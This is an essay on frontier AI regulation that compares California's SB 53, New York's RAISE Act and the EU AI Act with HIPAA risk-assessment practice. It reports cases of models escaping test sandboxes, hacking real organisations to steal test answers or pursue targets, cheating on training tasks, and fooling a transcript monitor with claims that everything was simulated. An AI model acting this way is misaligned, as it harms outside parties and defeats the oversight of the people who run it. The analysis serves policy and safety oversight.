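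That phrase lets the regulator challenge the quality of the work. The Commission can compare a developer's tests with the best available and show that they fall short. The standard also rises as methods improve, without anyone amending the law. But the standard depends on good methods existing, and even the industry's best practice fell well short in SaferAI's grading.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets out the details. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must show another adequate way of complying with the Act. Signatories can rely on the Code to show compliance. Meta declined to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which covers systemic risk.

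Under that chapter, developers must consider four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must define measurable risk tiers in terms of model capabilities. Before putting a model on the market, they must decide whether its risks are acceptable, with a safety margin for possible errors. They must also give the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, a report on the model that explains why they went ahead and under what conditions that justification would no longer hold. This last requirement comes close to the test of whether an assessment could change a decision, because the company must state in advance what would change its decision.

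| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, Commission enforcement from August 2026 |
| Main standard | Describe how the company "approaches" ten matters, and follow its own framework | Describe "in detail" how it "handles" the same ten, and follow its own framework | Assess and mitigate systemic risks, using state-of-the-art evaluations |
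| Thresholds | The developer's choice | The developer's choice | The developer's choice, but signatories must make them measurable |
| What the government receives | Summaries of internal-use assessments | The same, on a schedule the state accepts | From signatories, the framework and a full report on each model |
| What the public receives | The framework and a transparency report for each deployed model | The same | Summaries, where they help to reduce the risk |

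European regulators therefore see more than American regulators do, though the European public may see less than the American public. The American approach relies heavily on outsiders to read the published documents and complain about them, which is how the first public dispute under SB 53 began.

### Whether federal law overrides the states

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order does not itself repeal any state law. SB 53 gives way only where a federal law preempts it, and The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* described Congress as deadlocked in August 2026. The White House Accord that AI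 companies signed in September is voluntary. In November, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, treated the act as fully in force.

State legislatures are copying one another. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds an emerging consensus around making developers publish and carry out safety frameworks, and counts bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as part of it. If Congress writes a national standard, it will probably start from the same model and inherit its weaknesses.

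### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in February 2026. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes it as the first model that OpenAI treated as High risk in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's frontier AI framework. OpenAI had no definitive proof that the model was that capable, but chose the rating as a precaution because it could not rule the capability out. The model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's hacking tests, including one in which it succeeded in 12 of 15 simulated network attacks.

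A High rating triggers several safeguards, most of them meant to stop outsiders from stealing or misusing the model. Another set guards against the model itself deceiving staff or sabotaging research while the company uses it on a large scale in-house. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without this set. If so, OpenAI violated its own framework and therefore SB 53.

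OpenAI denied it. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who was "confident in our compliance" with the act. In the system card, OpenAI had already called the framework's wording "ambiguous". It said it had meant to require these safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. The spokesperson said the model had not shown such autonomy on proxy tests and that internal experts agreed.

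Critics rejected both parts of this. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, had read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked the autonomy in question, since an earlier, weaker model already led public benchmarks for autonomous work. It also argued that the company should in any case have clarified an unclear rule before the release. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

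To win a case, the Attorney General would have to show what the framework required, that the model met the condition, and that the safeguards were missing. OpenAI largely conceded the last point. It monitored its internal use of the model only after the fact, and it acknowledged that this would not be adequate for a formal report on safeguards against internal deployment risks.

Whether the model met the condition is much harder to settle, because OpenAI also acknowledged that it had no robust tests or thresholds for long-range autonomy. The evidence in the system card is mixed. OpenAI's own hacking tests suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model keep making progress on difficult tasks over tens of hours. But the model solved none of the challenges in an outside firm's test of planning and carrying out multi-stage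 attacks. Nobody can say whether these results amount to long-range autonomy, because OpenAI has not said how much autonomy counts.

OpenAI also handled its uncertainty about the two capabilities in opposite ways. It couldn't rule out dangerous hacking ability, so it assumed the model had it. It had no robust way to rule out long-range autonomy either, but there it relied on the lack of evidence. Both choices may be defensible, because the proxy tests did provide some information. But if a framework doesn't specify in advance what to assume when a capability can't be ruled out, the company decides after it has a finished model and a release date.

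The remaining question is what the framework required. In contract law, courts can read an unclear term against the party that wrote it, but SB 53 has no such rule for frameworks. It does tell courts to interpret the act liberally to achieve its purposes, which would help the Attorney General, but a judge may hesitate to fine a company for breaking a promise it plausibly denies making. It is also unclear whether OpenAI's explanation materially modified the framework or merely clarified what it had always meant. Only a material modification would have required the company to publish a revised framework and a justification within 30 days.

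The law did turn a disagreement about a corporate policy into a possible legal violation, and the published documents let outsiders identify the exact sentence at issue. But other developers are likely to respond by promising less or making vaguer promises, as Coglianese and Lazer's model would predict. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, complained of "how low the floor SB 53 sets is", since a company can adopt any plan it likes as long as it follows the plan and is honest about it.

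### The same safeguard five months later

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models, including the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol, had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to a hacking test. Nolan (2026) reports in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has …* that the models had apparently worked on their own for days. Johnston said nobody could now dispute the models' long-range autonomy and asked where the misalignment safeguards were.

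The incident also exposed vague wording in how the framework defines its highest risk level, Critical. OpenAI had promised to halt development of any model that reached this level, which for cybersecurity includes finding and exploiting unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in well-defended systems. Several experts thought the models had reached it. Johnston agreed but thought this was open to dispute, because it was unclear whether the flaws the models exploited were severe enough to count. OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether it thought the models had crossed the threshold, and promised a technical report after a review.

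Since January 2026, a company of OpenAI's size in California has had to keep the promises in its framework, though it may still choose most of what it promises. Nolan's description of the framework as a voluntary commitment is therefore now only half true.

OpenAI also did not have to report the break-in to the state. Officials said it fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). A reportable incident must involve death, injury, catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. This high bar for harm is a more convincing explanation than the exclusion for safety evaluations, which KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* also cites. The act's exclusion covers only evaluations designed to elicit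 deception, and OpenAI was testing hacking ability.

In August, with days left in the legislative session, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. Three months later, Ziosi and colleagues still listed serious-incident reporting among the areas California needed to improve.

### The proposal to make HIPAA more prescriptive

HHS has had much longer to find out what flexible wording costs. On 6 January 2025 it published a proposal to rewrite the Security Rule that would reverse much of the choice CMS had made in 2003. Its biggest change would be to abolish the "addressable" category, with limited exceptions, so that organisations could no longer document their way out of a safeguard. They would have to:

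- encrypt ePHI, both in storage and in transit
- use multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password
- scan for vulnerabilities every six months and hire or assign experts to attack their systems every year
- install patches for critical flaws within 15 days
- check their own compliance with the rule every year

The risk analysis would stay, but with required contents. Each organisation would have to keep an inventory of its technology and a map of how ePHI moves through its network, update both at least once a year, and use them to write down the threats, the vulnerabilities and a risk level for each combination of threat and vulnerability. Much of this comes from the nine elements in OCR's 2010 guidance, which would become binding for the first time. An organisation that sent OCR a generic template would then be missing specific required items.

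HHS argued that many organisations had treated addressable safeguards as optional, and that attacks had become far worse. Reports of large breaches doubled between 2018 and 2023, and breaches in 2023 affected more than 167 million people. The problem grew under the flexible rule, but this doesn't show that the flexibility caused it, since criminals also attacked many other industries more often in those years.

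A court case shows more directly why precise wording matters. OCR had fined the University of Texas M.D. Anderson Cancer Center $4.3 million after a thief stole an unencrypted laptop and staff lost two unencrypted USB drives, all containing patient data. In 2021 a federal appeals court threw out the penalty. The rule required "a mechanism" for encryption. The hospital had one, since it had bought an encryption tool and written a policy, and the court found nothing in the wording that required the mechanism to work on every device. Under the proposed rule, OCR would need to prove little more than that the laptop was unencrypted.

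In February 2025 the College of Healthcare Information Management Executives, which represents hospitals' technology chiefs, and other provider groups asked President Trump to withdraw the proposal, calling its costs and deadlines unreasonable. HHS had estimated that the changes would cost about $9 billion in the first year, and organisations would have had roughly eight months from the final rule to comply. The groups also argued that the proposal conflicted with a 2021 law that requires HHS to give organisations credit for recognised security practices they have adopted voluntarily. The American Hospital Association has long said that much of the stolen data comes from vendors and other companies that hospitals do not control.

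The objection about cost is serious for a rural hospital that loses money, and for a two-doctor practice. A small clinic that must pay for a yearly simulated attack cannot spend that money on the worse problem its own analysis found. HHS replied that the rule would pay for itself if it reduced the number of people affected by breaches by 7 to 16 per cent, but the clinic would pay for compliance while the savings went largely to patients and insurers. The objection about vendors is weaker, because the proposal would also bind business associates and make them confirm their safeguards to their clients every year.

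HHS has only proposed the new rule, though some websites describe it as final. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, HHS has moved the projected date for final action from May 2026 to July 2027 and reclassified the work as a "long term action". The firm's lawyers expect only some of the proposals to survive, probably the less controversial ones. Until HHS takes final action, the 2003 wording and its addressable safeguards still apply.

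### What a frontier AI law could fix in advance

The hospitals' best arguments don't apply well to AI. Large frontier developers have revenues above $500 million by definition, so the cost of keeping an inventory or hiring a tester is trivial for them. They are also fewer and more alike than hospitals, which makes uniform rules more workable.

The bigger obstacle is how quickly AI safety tests change. Encryption was a sensible precaution in 2003 and still is, but OpenAI changed its hacking tests in some way with several major releases between April 2025 and February 2026, adding harder scenarios and dropping tasks that had become trivial. A law that had named the April tests and a pass mark would have been out of date within a year, and developers could have trained their models to reach that mark. The main technical number in SB 53 is the threshold of 10^26 operations that determines which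 models it covers, and the legislature ordered a yearly review even of that.

Legislators can specify how a developer must write its rules, since that does not depend on which tests are current. For example, a clearer version of the clause that caused the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex would require the misalignment safeguards for every model rated High in cybersecurity, unless a named test, with a pass mark set beforehand, shows that the model cannot work alone for longer than a stated time. If the developer has no such test, the safeguards would apply. The developer would still choose the test and the length of time, but a regulator could establish a violation from two documents and a date.

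A legislature could write that default into the law, so that a developer without a valid test for one of its own conditions must treat the condition as met. Developers might then delete the conditions, and the safeguards with them, because SB 53 lets them decide what to promise in their frameworks. Frameworks would therefore need some minimum contents that developers cannot remove. The EU's requirement of measurable tiers is one example, at least for companies that sign the Code, and OpenAI's undefined condition of long-range autonomy would fit it badly. New York could add others if its legislature passed the bill on minimum standards.

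California has not yet decided how detailed frameworks should be, and Ziosi and colleagues list this among the early choices that will shape how the state manages AI risks for years. A simpler step would be to find unclear clauses before they cause a dispute. Another bill in the New York State Senate would have an outside verifier report each year on whether a developer had followed its framework, and on where the framework needs more "clarity and detail" for anyone to judge that. A verifier reading OpenAI's framework in 2025 might have asked what role long-range autonomy played in it, and OpenAI could have answered before it had a model waiting for release.

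## What the assessment must cover and when it must be redone

OCR's list of elements puts scope and data collection before threats because clear rules protect only the systems staff apply them to. If nobody has listed the old server in the clinic's basement, nobody will rate the risk to the records on it, however carefully staff assess everything else.

Under HIPAA, the assessment must cover all ePHI, wherever it is. In its guidance, HHS mentions hard drives, CDs, smart cards and floppy disks, and everything from a single workstation to a network linking several sites. It also suggests asking whether vendors or consultants hold any of the data, because a clinic's records may be on computers its staff have never seen. The rule is simple, but finding all the ePHI is harder. When HHS listed the common faults in the 2016-2017 risk analyses, the first was failure to identify and assess the risks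 to all ePHI.

### How a narrower programme produced partial analyses

Some organisations had a particular reason to leave data out of their risk analyses. The federal government's Medicare and Medicaid EHR Incentive Programs, as they were then called, encouraged hospitals and doctors to adopt certified electronic record systems. CMS required participants to conduct or review a security risk analysis in line with the Security Rule, but only for the ePHI that those systems created or maintained. A clinic could satisfy CMS by analysing its record system properly, without ever looking at the spreadsheets on its laptops or the scans on the basement server.

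OCR later asked organisations to prove that they managed their risks. Those with some evidence commonly sent the document they had prepared for the incentive programme, which HHS judged incomplete because of its narrow scope. This could happen without deception, since the document had the right title and followed the right method, and another agency in the same department had asked for it.

An analysis that covers only one system out of ten can still be specific, well evidenced and able to change decisions. A reviewer can catch the omission only by comparing the systems in the analysis with a list compiled for another purpose, such as purchase invoices or a log of devices on the network. The inventory in HHS's proposed rule would help, if the people who compile it look beyond the record system.

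Frontier AI laws could have a similar effect. The most visible duty under SB 53 is the public report on each model that a large developer deploys. A company that puts great effort into that report may come to treat it as the whole risk assessment, even though its staff and contractors may have been using the model for months before release.

### An inventory for an AI developer

Just as a hospital has to list where its data is, an AI developer has to list where its models are. A model's name is not enough, because the copy that customers use may have filters that block requests for help with hacking, while the copy in a hacking test runs without them and has instructions to break into something. Each entry should record the model's version, the safeguards in operation, the systems it can reach, who can use it, and who is responsible for it.

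No law covers all these places equally well. METR (2026), an independent organisation that tests frontier models, summarises the duties in the American and European laws, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) sets out the American definitions. The table applies these duties and definitions to six kinds of entry. Fine-tuned versions are models the developer has trained further, often for a particular purpose.

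| Entry | What the developer may overlook without it | California, New York and Illinois | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models in training | Dangerous abilities or habits that appear before release | A company counts as a developer once it starts training, but owes no public report until it deploys the model | The Act's definition excludes models in research or development before they reach the market |
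| Unreleased models in internal use | Sabotage or mistakes by a model with access to the company's own systems | The framework must cover internal use, and the state receives summaries | The developer owes a report on the model only before putting it on the market |
| Test environments | Attacks on outsiders by a model running without its usual safeguards | No separate item | Indirectly, through duties on security and serious incidents |
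| Fine-tuned versions | Safeguards that the extra training has weakened | Computing power for modifications counts towards the threshold, and deploying a substantially modified model requires a new report | A new model needs outside evaluation unless it is similarly safe or safer |
| Stored weights | Theft, or a model copying itself out | The framework must describe the protections | Signatories must guard at least against non-state attackers and insiders, including the model itself |
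| Outside parties with access | Poor security at a partner company | The framework and public report must describe the use of outside evaluators | Outside evaluators for each new frontier model, and at least every six months for the most capable |

Illinois's law follows California's definitions closely, as Davis Wright Tremaine points out, so it has much the same gaps. Its yearly audits may not close them, because the auditor checks whether a company has followed its framework and published its reports, and so may not check a test environment that the framework never mentions.

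SB 53 covers internal use, and a company could reasonably count a hacking test as internal use. But the company could also see the test only as a way to assess risk, and never ask what might go wrong during the test.

Under the European Code, outside evaluators should have adequate access to the model. According to METR, this may include a version with minimal safeguards, as far as security allows. Such access is useful because filters can hide what the underlying model can do, but a conscientious developer may then regularly give the least restrained copy of its newest model to another company. Under HIPAA, a contractor with comparable access to patient data would be a business associate, with its own legal duty to analyse the risks. SB 53, by contrast, places its duties on the developer.

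### Models under test in 2026

After OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face in July 2026, Anthropic searched its own records for similar cases. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents, among 141,006 test runs, in which Anthropic's models broke into real organisations' systems. Each model was supposed to attack a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Its instructions said that it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm in whose environment the tests ran, and neither company had noticed.

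The models reacted differently to real systems. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in its written reasoning that its target was a real company, and carried on. An internal research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly reasoned that it was in a simulation, and harmful software it released ran on 15 outside systems.

In early April, Anthropic had started a company-wide effort to strengthen its security, moving roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. It had also extended its monitoring of the AI agents that its own staff used. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that this work missed evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all." The danger came from what the test range was connected to, though Anthropic had pointed out in July that a range may seem low-risk when everything inside it is fictional.

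An assessment of the released products would not have revealed this danger. Anthropic found that the filters on Claude Fable 5, a model for general use, would have blocked all three incidents, so an assessor could have correctly rated that product's risk as low. But the company had run the tests without such filters to measure what the models could do.

A list would not have been enough by itself either. Before July, both companies would have written "no internet access" next to this environment, in good faith. The entry needed supporting evidence, and Anthropic now asks its partners to verify the isolation before every evaluation. OpenAI's environment, by contrast, was meant to be closed, and its models got out through a previously unknown flaw. Its assessors needed to ask whether the barrier would hold against the abilities they were testing. The Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other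 attorneys general allege that OpenAI never confirmed that it would.

In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions online. Because the model had this access, the testers had to rely on clear limits and on a person or an automated system checking whether it kept to them, rather than on isolation.

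An existing monitor would probably have missed the worst incident even if it had covered the test environments. When Anthropic tried this monitor, which reviews transcripts after the fact, on the Mythos 5 incident, it flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions because it treated the model's written reasoning that everything was simulated as true. When the company removed that reasoning from the transcript, the figure rose to about 50 per cent. The company's newer monitors, which can block an action before it happens, caught such behaviour reliably.

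Anthropic's first search for incidents was also too narrow. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September, reports that the search missed a set of transcripts with internet access. Anthropic found them in August while gathering records for METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, reviewed 9.2 million of them more closely with Claude's help, and found nothing else as serious. With a verified register of test environments and their connections, the investigators would have known where to begin.

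OpenAI's request that California extend SB 53 to training and evaluation would fill part of this gap. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, as arguing that the likely costs to smaller rivals could protect OpenAI from competition, though he accepts that the safeguards may also be necessary. OpenAI said its new precautions had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". But SB 53's heavier duties already apply only to large developers, so the legislature could add testing to those duties without extending them to start-ups.

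### Deadlines and triggers

An inventory starts to go out of date as soon as it is complete. The Security Rule lets each organisation decide when to update, and HHS notes that some update every year and others every three years. Under HHS guidance, a security incident is a reason to reassess, as are changes in technology, staff and ownership.

The auditors saw two very different results of this freedom. The small provider kept improving its analysis between 2010 and 2015. Another organisation, unlike most of those audited, had an appropriate risk management plan in 2013, but HHS found that it had not updated the plan since. An auditor who visited both in 2013 might have preferred the second organisation. Three years later, its plan took no account of anything staff had bought, connected or lost since 2013.

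Under a yearly deadline, an inspector would have caught the second organisation immediately by reading the date on its assessment. But staff can meet a deadline by changing only the date. A trigger requires a new assessment when a particular event happens, but somebody has to notice the event and admit that it counts.

**An incident.** HHS's guidance covers only incidents at the organisation itself, but frontier developers build similar models and test them in similar ways, so each should also reassess its risks when another has a serious accident. Anthropic's January incident went unnoticed until August, and the earliest of the other three, from April, went unnoticed until July. The first two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not detected anything either. Anthropic looked for these incidents because a competitor had one, and it might otherwise still not know about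 them.

One reassessment may not be enough. In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in its models. By September it had concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing. It also ran a simulation of one incident on other models. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in 31 and 33 per cent. The company warns that these rates are probably higher than they would be in a fixed environment, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour. Even so, they are a reason to reassess the newer models as well as the one involved in the incident.

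When a new capability triggers a reassessment, the developer can act before any harm occurs. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, OpenAI said in August that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached a safety threshold for autonomous cyberattacks, and the company paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger controls.

A trigger can depend on a forecast. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy sets a threshold that is met when the company observes or expects AI progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research. Cotra (2026) used a METR investigation to argue in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already crossed it, when the company was still writing that it "may imminently" do so. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from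 future models. If the policy had counted only observed progress, the company could have kept disputing the measurements.

**A new use.** Turning off a filter for a test, connecting a model to the internet or giving a new partner access may create more risk than a small improvement to the model. Each of these also changes an entry in the inventory, so a developer could require a risk review before anyone adds or changes an entry. HHS similarly recommends that organisations analyse risks while planning a new technology, so that they have less to repair afterwards.

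Anthropic has tried this with the environments in which it trains its models. By spring 2026 it was producing them faster than it could vet them. In April it froze all changes for about a month, flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments for problems, and required staff to get each repaired environment recertified before using it. Even so, Anthropic found that human reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms. But checks during training can change decisions. In February the company had discarded three days of training on one model after noticing signs that it was learning to cheat on its tasks.

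### Legal intervals and the pace of AI

How long an assessment stays useful depends on how fast the models change. One measure of that change is the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that an AI agent can complete with a given reliability, usually 50%. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's tasks, which mostly involve software, are doubling about every 3.6 months. If that pace continues, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/3.6) in *t* months.

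| Interval | Where it appears | Growth in the time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Summaries of internal-use assessments in California | 1.8 times |
| 6 months | Outside evaluation of the most capable models under the EU Code | 3.2 times |
| 1 year | Independent audits in Illinois, from 2028 | 10 times |
| 3 years | An interval that HHS mentions for some health organisations | About 1,000 times |

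The last figure is not a reliable forecast, but it shows why an interval that suits a clinic can't simply be copied into an AI law. The yearly figure is more robust. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times, and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. An error of that size would put yearly growth between about 8 and 13 times. The horizons are less certain, since a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler also could not rule out that METR had used more skilled people as a baseline for the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time.

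A model's time horizon is relevant to risk because long, independent work was the ability at issue in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, and Anthropic's four incidents each involved runs of about 10 to 34 hours. An assessment that assumed a model would stop after an hour would have been badly wrong. But a time horizon does not measure risk itself. A model that can work ten times as long on software is not necessarily ten times as dangerous, and its knowledge of biology may hardly have changed.

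The yearly intervals matter less than they seem to for public models, because each new release requires a new report. There is a larger gap for models that a company uses or tests for months without releasing them. California's three-month schedule fits this case best, but it governs when a developer sends its summaries and doesn't set how often the developer must make a new assessment.

Requiring a full assessment every three months could easily produce a document that staff copy from the previous quarter. A short update would be more useful if it reassessed only the inventory entries that had changed and explained why the old conclusions still held for the rest. Lawmakers could also require a full assessment whenever a named measure of capability had doubled since the last one, with a maximum interval between assessments in case it never did. The maximum is necessary because, as Kinniment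 and colleagues warn, capabilities are getting harder to measure. Once the best models pass nearly every task in a test, their scores stop rising even if their abilities keep improving, so a rule based on those scores would never require a new assessment.

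## Rating the risks and acting on the ratings

With an up-to-date inventory, an assessor knows which systems need attention, but not how dangerous each one is or what to do about it. Under HIPAA, the organisation rates the risks itself, and its ratings affect what it is legally required to do. The Security Rule requires protection against threats that an organisation can reasonably anticipate, and HHS expects the organisation's own likelihood estimates to influence which threats those are. A clinic that rates theft as very unlikely can therefore argue that it doesn't need to protect against it. Acting on the ratings matters just as much. In the 2016-2017 audits, several organisations with an adequate risk analysis still failed on risk management, and OCR has since begun to pursue such failures in its investigations.

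### From a named threat to a decision

A complete entry in a risk assessment begins with a named threat and ends with a decision that a particular person must carry out by a particular date. Suppose a hospital department has 40 laptops with unencrypted disks, and each has a 5 per cent chance of going missing in a given year. On average, the department will lose two a year. If the losses are independent, the chance of losing at least one in a given year is 1 − 0.95^40, or about 87 per cent.

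In a template, the same risk might appear as "medium". A manager who reads that can't tell whether to expect a loss this year or once in a decade. The table continues the example through the remaining steps, assuming each laptop holds 500 patients' records.

| Step | Template entry | Worked entry (illustration) |
|---|---|---|
| Threat and vulnerability | Loss or theft of portable devices | Loss or theft of any of 40 laptops with unencrypted disks |
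| Likelihood | Medium | 5% a year for each laptop, 87% for at least one |
| Impact | High | 500 patients' records per laptop |
| Level of risk | Medium | 1,000 records exposed a year on average |
| Safeguard | Staff should follow the security policy | Encrypt 38 laptops (the other two are too old) |
| Residual risk | Low | 10% chance a year of losing an unencrypted laptop, 50 records a year on average |
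| Decision | Accept | Replace the two old laptops, and remove patient data from them today |
| Owner and date | IT department, ongoing | Head of IT, 31 March |

The arithmetic takes a minute and lets the manager compare safeguards. If cable locks halved each laptop's chance of going missing, to 2.5 per cent, the department would still have a 64 per cent chance of losing at least one. Encrypting 38 of the 40 would reduce the risk far more, although encryption doesn't protect a laptop with its password taped to the lid. A manager who knew only that the risk was "medium" could reasonably have bought the locks instead.

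The department also needs evidence for the 5 per cent. Suppose its log shows six lost laptops over the past three years. With so few losses, the true yearly rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 11 per cent, and the chance of losing at least one laptop this year would be between 55 and 99 per cent. That range is wide, but an estimate only has to be precise enough to settle the decision, and the department should encrypt its laptops at either end of the range.

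Treating the laptop losses as independent is also an assumption. If all 40 laptops are kept in one storeroom overnight, and the main danger is a burglar taking them all, a 5 per cent yearly chance of burglary still gives an average of two lost laptops a year. But the department would lose none in most years, and a burglary would take all 40 laptops and 20,000 patients' records in one night. The entry should describe that possibility, because it can't be seen from the average.

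### How averaging hides the largest risks

Once an organisation has rated likelihood and impact, it has to combine the two ratings. HHS suggests that it might assign a level of risk "based on the average" of them. Averaging is simple but can be badly misleading, as a second illustration shows, using ratings from 1 to 5.

| Risk (illustration) | Likelihood | Impact | Average | What the ratings stand for | Expected loss |
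|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in to the central database | 1 | 5 | 3 | 0.1% chance of losing 1,000,000 records | 1,000 records |
| Misdirected file transfer | 3 | 3 | 3 | 10% chance of losing 1,000 records | 100 records |

The two risks get the same rating, although the expected loss from the first (probability times size) is ten times as large. Averaging fails here because the steps on the two scales have different sizes. Going from 1 to 3 multiplies the likelihood by 100, but going from 3 to 5 multiplies the impact by 1,000. If an impact of 5 stood for 100,000 records, both expected losses would be 100 and the equal ratings would be correct. Multiplying the two ratings is worse than averaging them, because it gives the database a 5 and the file transfer a 9, which ranks the smaller risk first.

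HHS doesn't require averaging, so an organisation can avoid most of this by writing down what each rating stands for and keeping the original estimates beside it.

The problem is more serious for frontier AI because almost every catastrophic risk combines a low likelihood with the highest possible impact. Under averaging, a catastrophe with a likelihood of 1 scores at most 3, the same as a moderately likely event that does moderate harm.

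Expected loss isn't a complete measure either. A one-in-1,000 chance of 50,000 deaths has the same expected loss as the certainty of 50 deaths, but few people would treat the two alike. A society may never recover from some disasters, and nobody can learn from them afterwards. An assessor should therefore report the worst plausible outcome along with the expected loss.

### What 300 clean tests prove

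Assessors are most tempted to write "none" when they rate residual risk. Suppose a developer's testers try 300 times to get dangerous help from a model, and the safeguards block every attempt. Safeguards that fail on average once in every 100 attempts would pass all 300 tests with a probability of 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent. So at 95 per cent confidence, the result rules out only failure rates above roughly 1 per cent. (Dividing three by the number of tests gives a quick approximation of this limit.) If people make 100,000 real attempts, up to about 1,000 could succeed.

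The real number may be much lower, even zero, but the tests don't establish that. To rule out a failure rate above one in 100,000, the developer would need about 300,000 tests without a failure.

Even the 1 per cent holds only if the tests are independent of one another and resemble real attempts. If the 300 prompts are rewordings of ten basic ideas, they are closer to ten tests, and ten clean tests are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26 per cent. Real attackers also look for weak points and share what they find. One of them may discover a universal jailbreak, a trick that lets anyone who knows it get round the safeguards for almost any request. The estimate may also be too high, because many people who ask a model for something forbidden are less skilled than professional testers.

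An entry that reads "no failures in testing" should also state how many tests were run, how they differed, who designed them, and how many real attempts the developer expects.

### How AI developers assess risk

Frontier developers follow much the same steps as the hospital department, under different names. They begin with a threat model, which describes who or what could cause a catastrophe with the model and how. They run capability evaluations to find out whether the model could contribute in the way described, and compare the results with a capability threshold. If the model crosses the threshold, they add safeguards and test them. The risk that remains is called the residual risk, and somebody decides whether to go ahead.

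A good threat model specifies the attacker as well as the harm. Anthropic's current policy separates two threats from chemical and biological weapons. In the first, a model significantly helps people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a known kind of weapon. In the second, a well-funded team uses a model to develop a new kind of weapon, which would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. The two threats call for different tests, because a model that explains laboratory basics could greatly help people with basic training but be of no use to the team.

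OpenAI's evaluation of Astra in August 2026 illustrates the next step and some of its difficulties. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes increasingly demanding tests. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which measures the ability to turn known software flaws into working attacks. A perfect score is hard to interpret, since a harder test might have revealed more ability, and the model might have seen some of the answers in its training data. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported yet. Experts then tested Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system. It built one attack that broke out of the browser's defences when the browser opened a web file, and another that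 gave an ordinary user full control of the computer.

OpenAI compared these results with the Critical level in its framework. A model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

A model that crosses a capability threshold does not necessarily pose a high risk, because risk also depends on who can use the model, how often they misuse it and what stands in their way. A very capable model on an isolated computer may be less dangerous than a weaker one with 100 million users. So a developer that stops at the capability evaluation has estimated only part of the likelihood of harm.

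In OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got past the model's own refusals therefore fell from 41 to 8.5 per cent, a drop of about four-fifths. Other layers, including automated classifiers that screen conversations, have to catch the rest. If a classifier caught 99 per cent of the remaining requests, fewer than one in 1,000 of the total would get through. That assumes requests that get past the model are no more likely than others to get past the classifier, but a skilled attacker will write requests that get past both.

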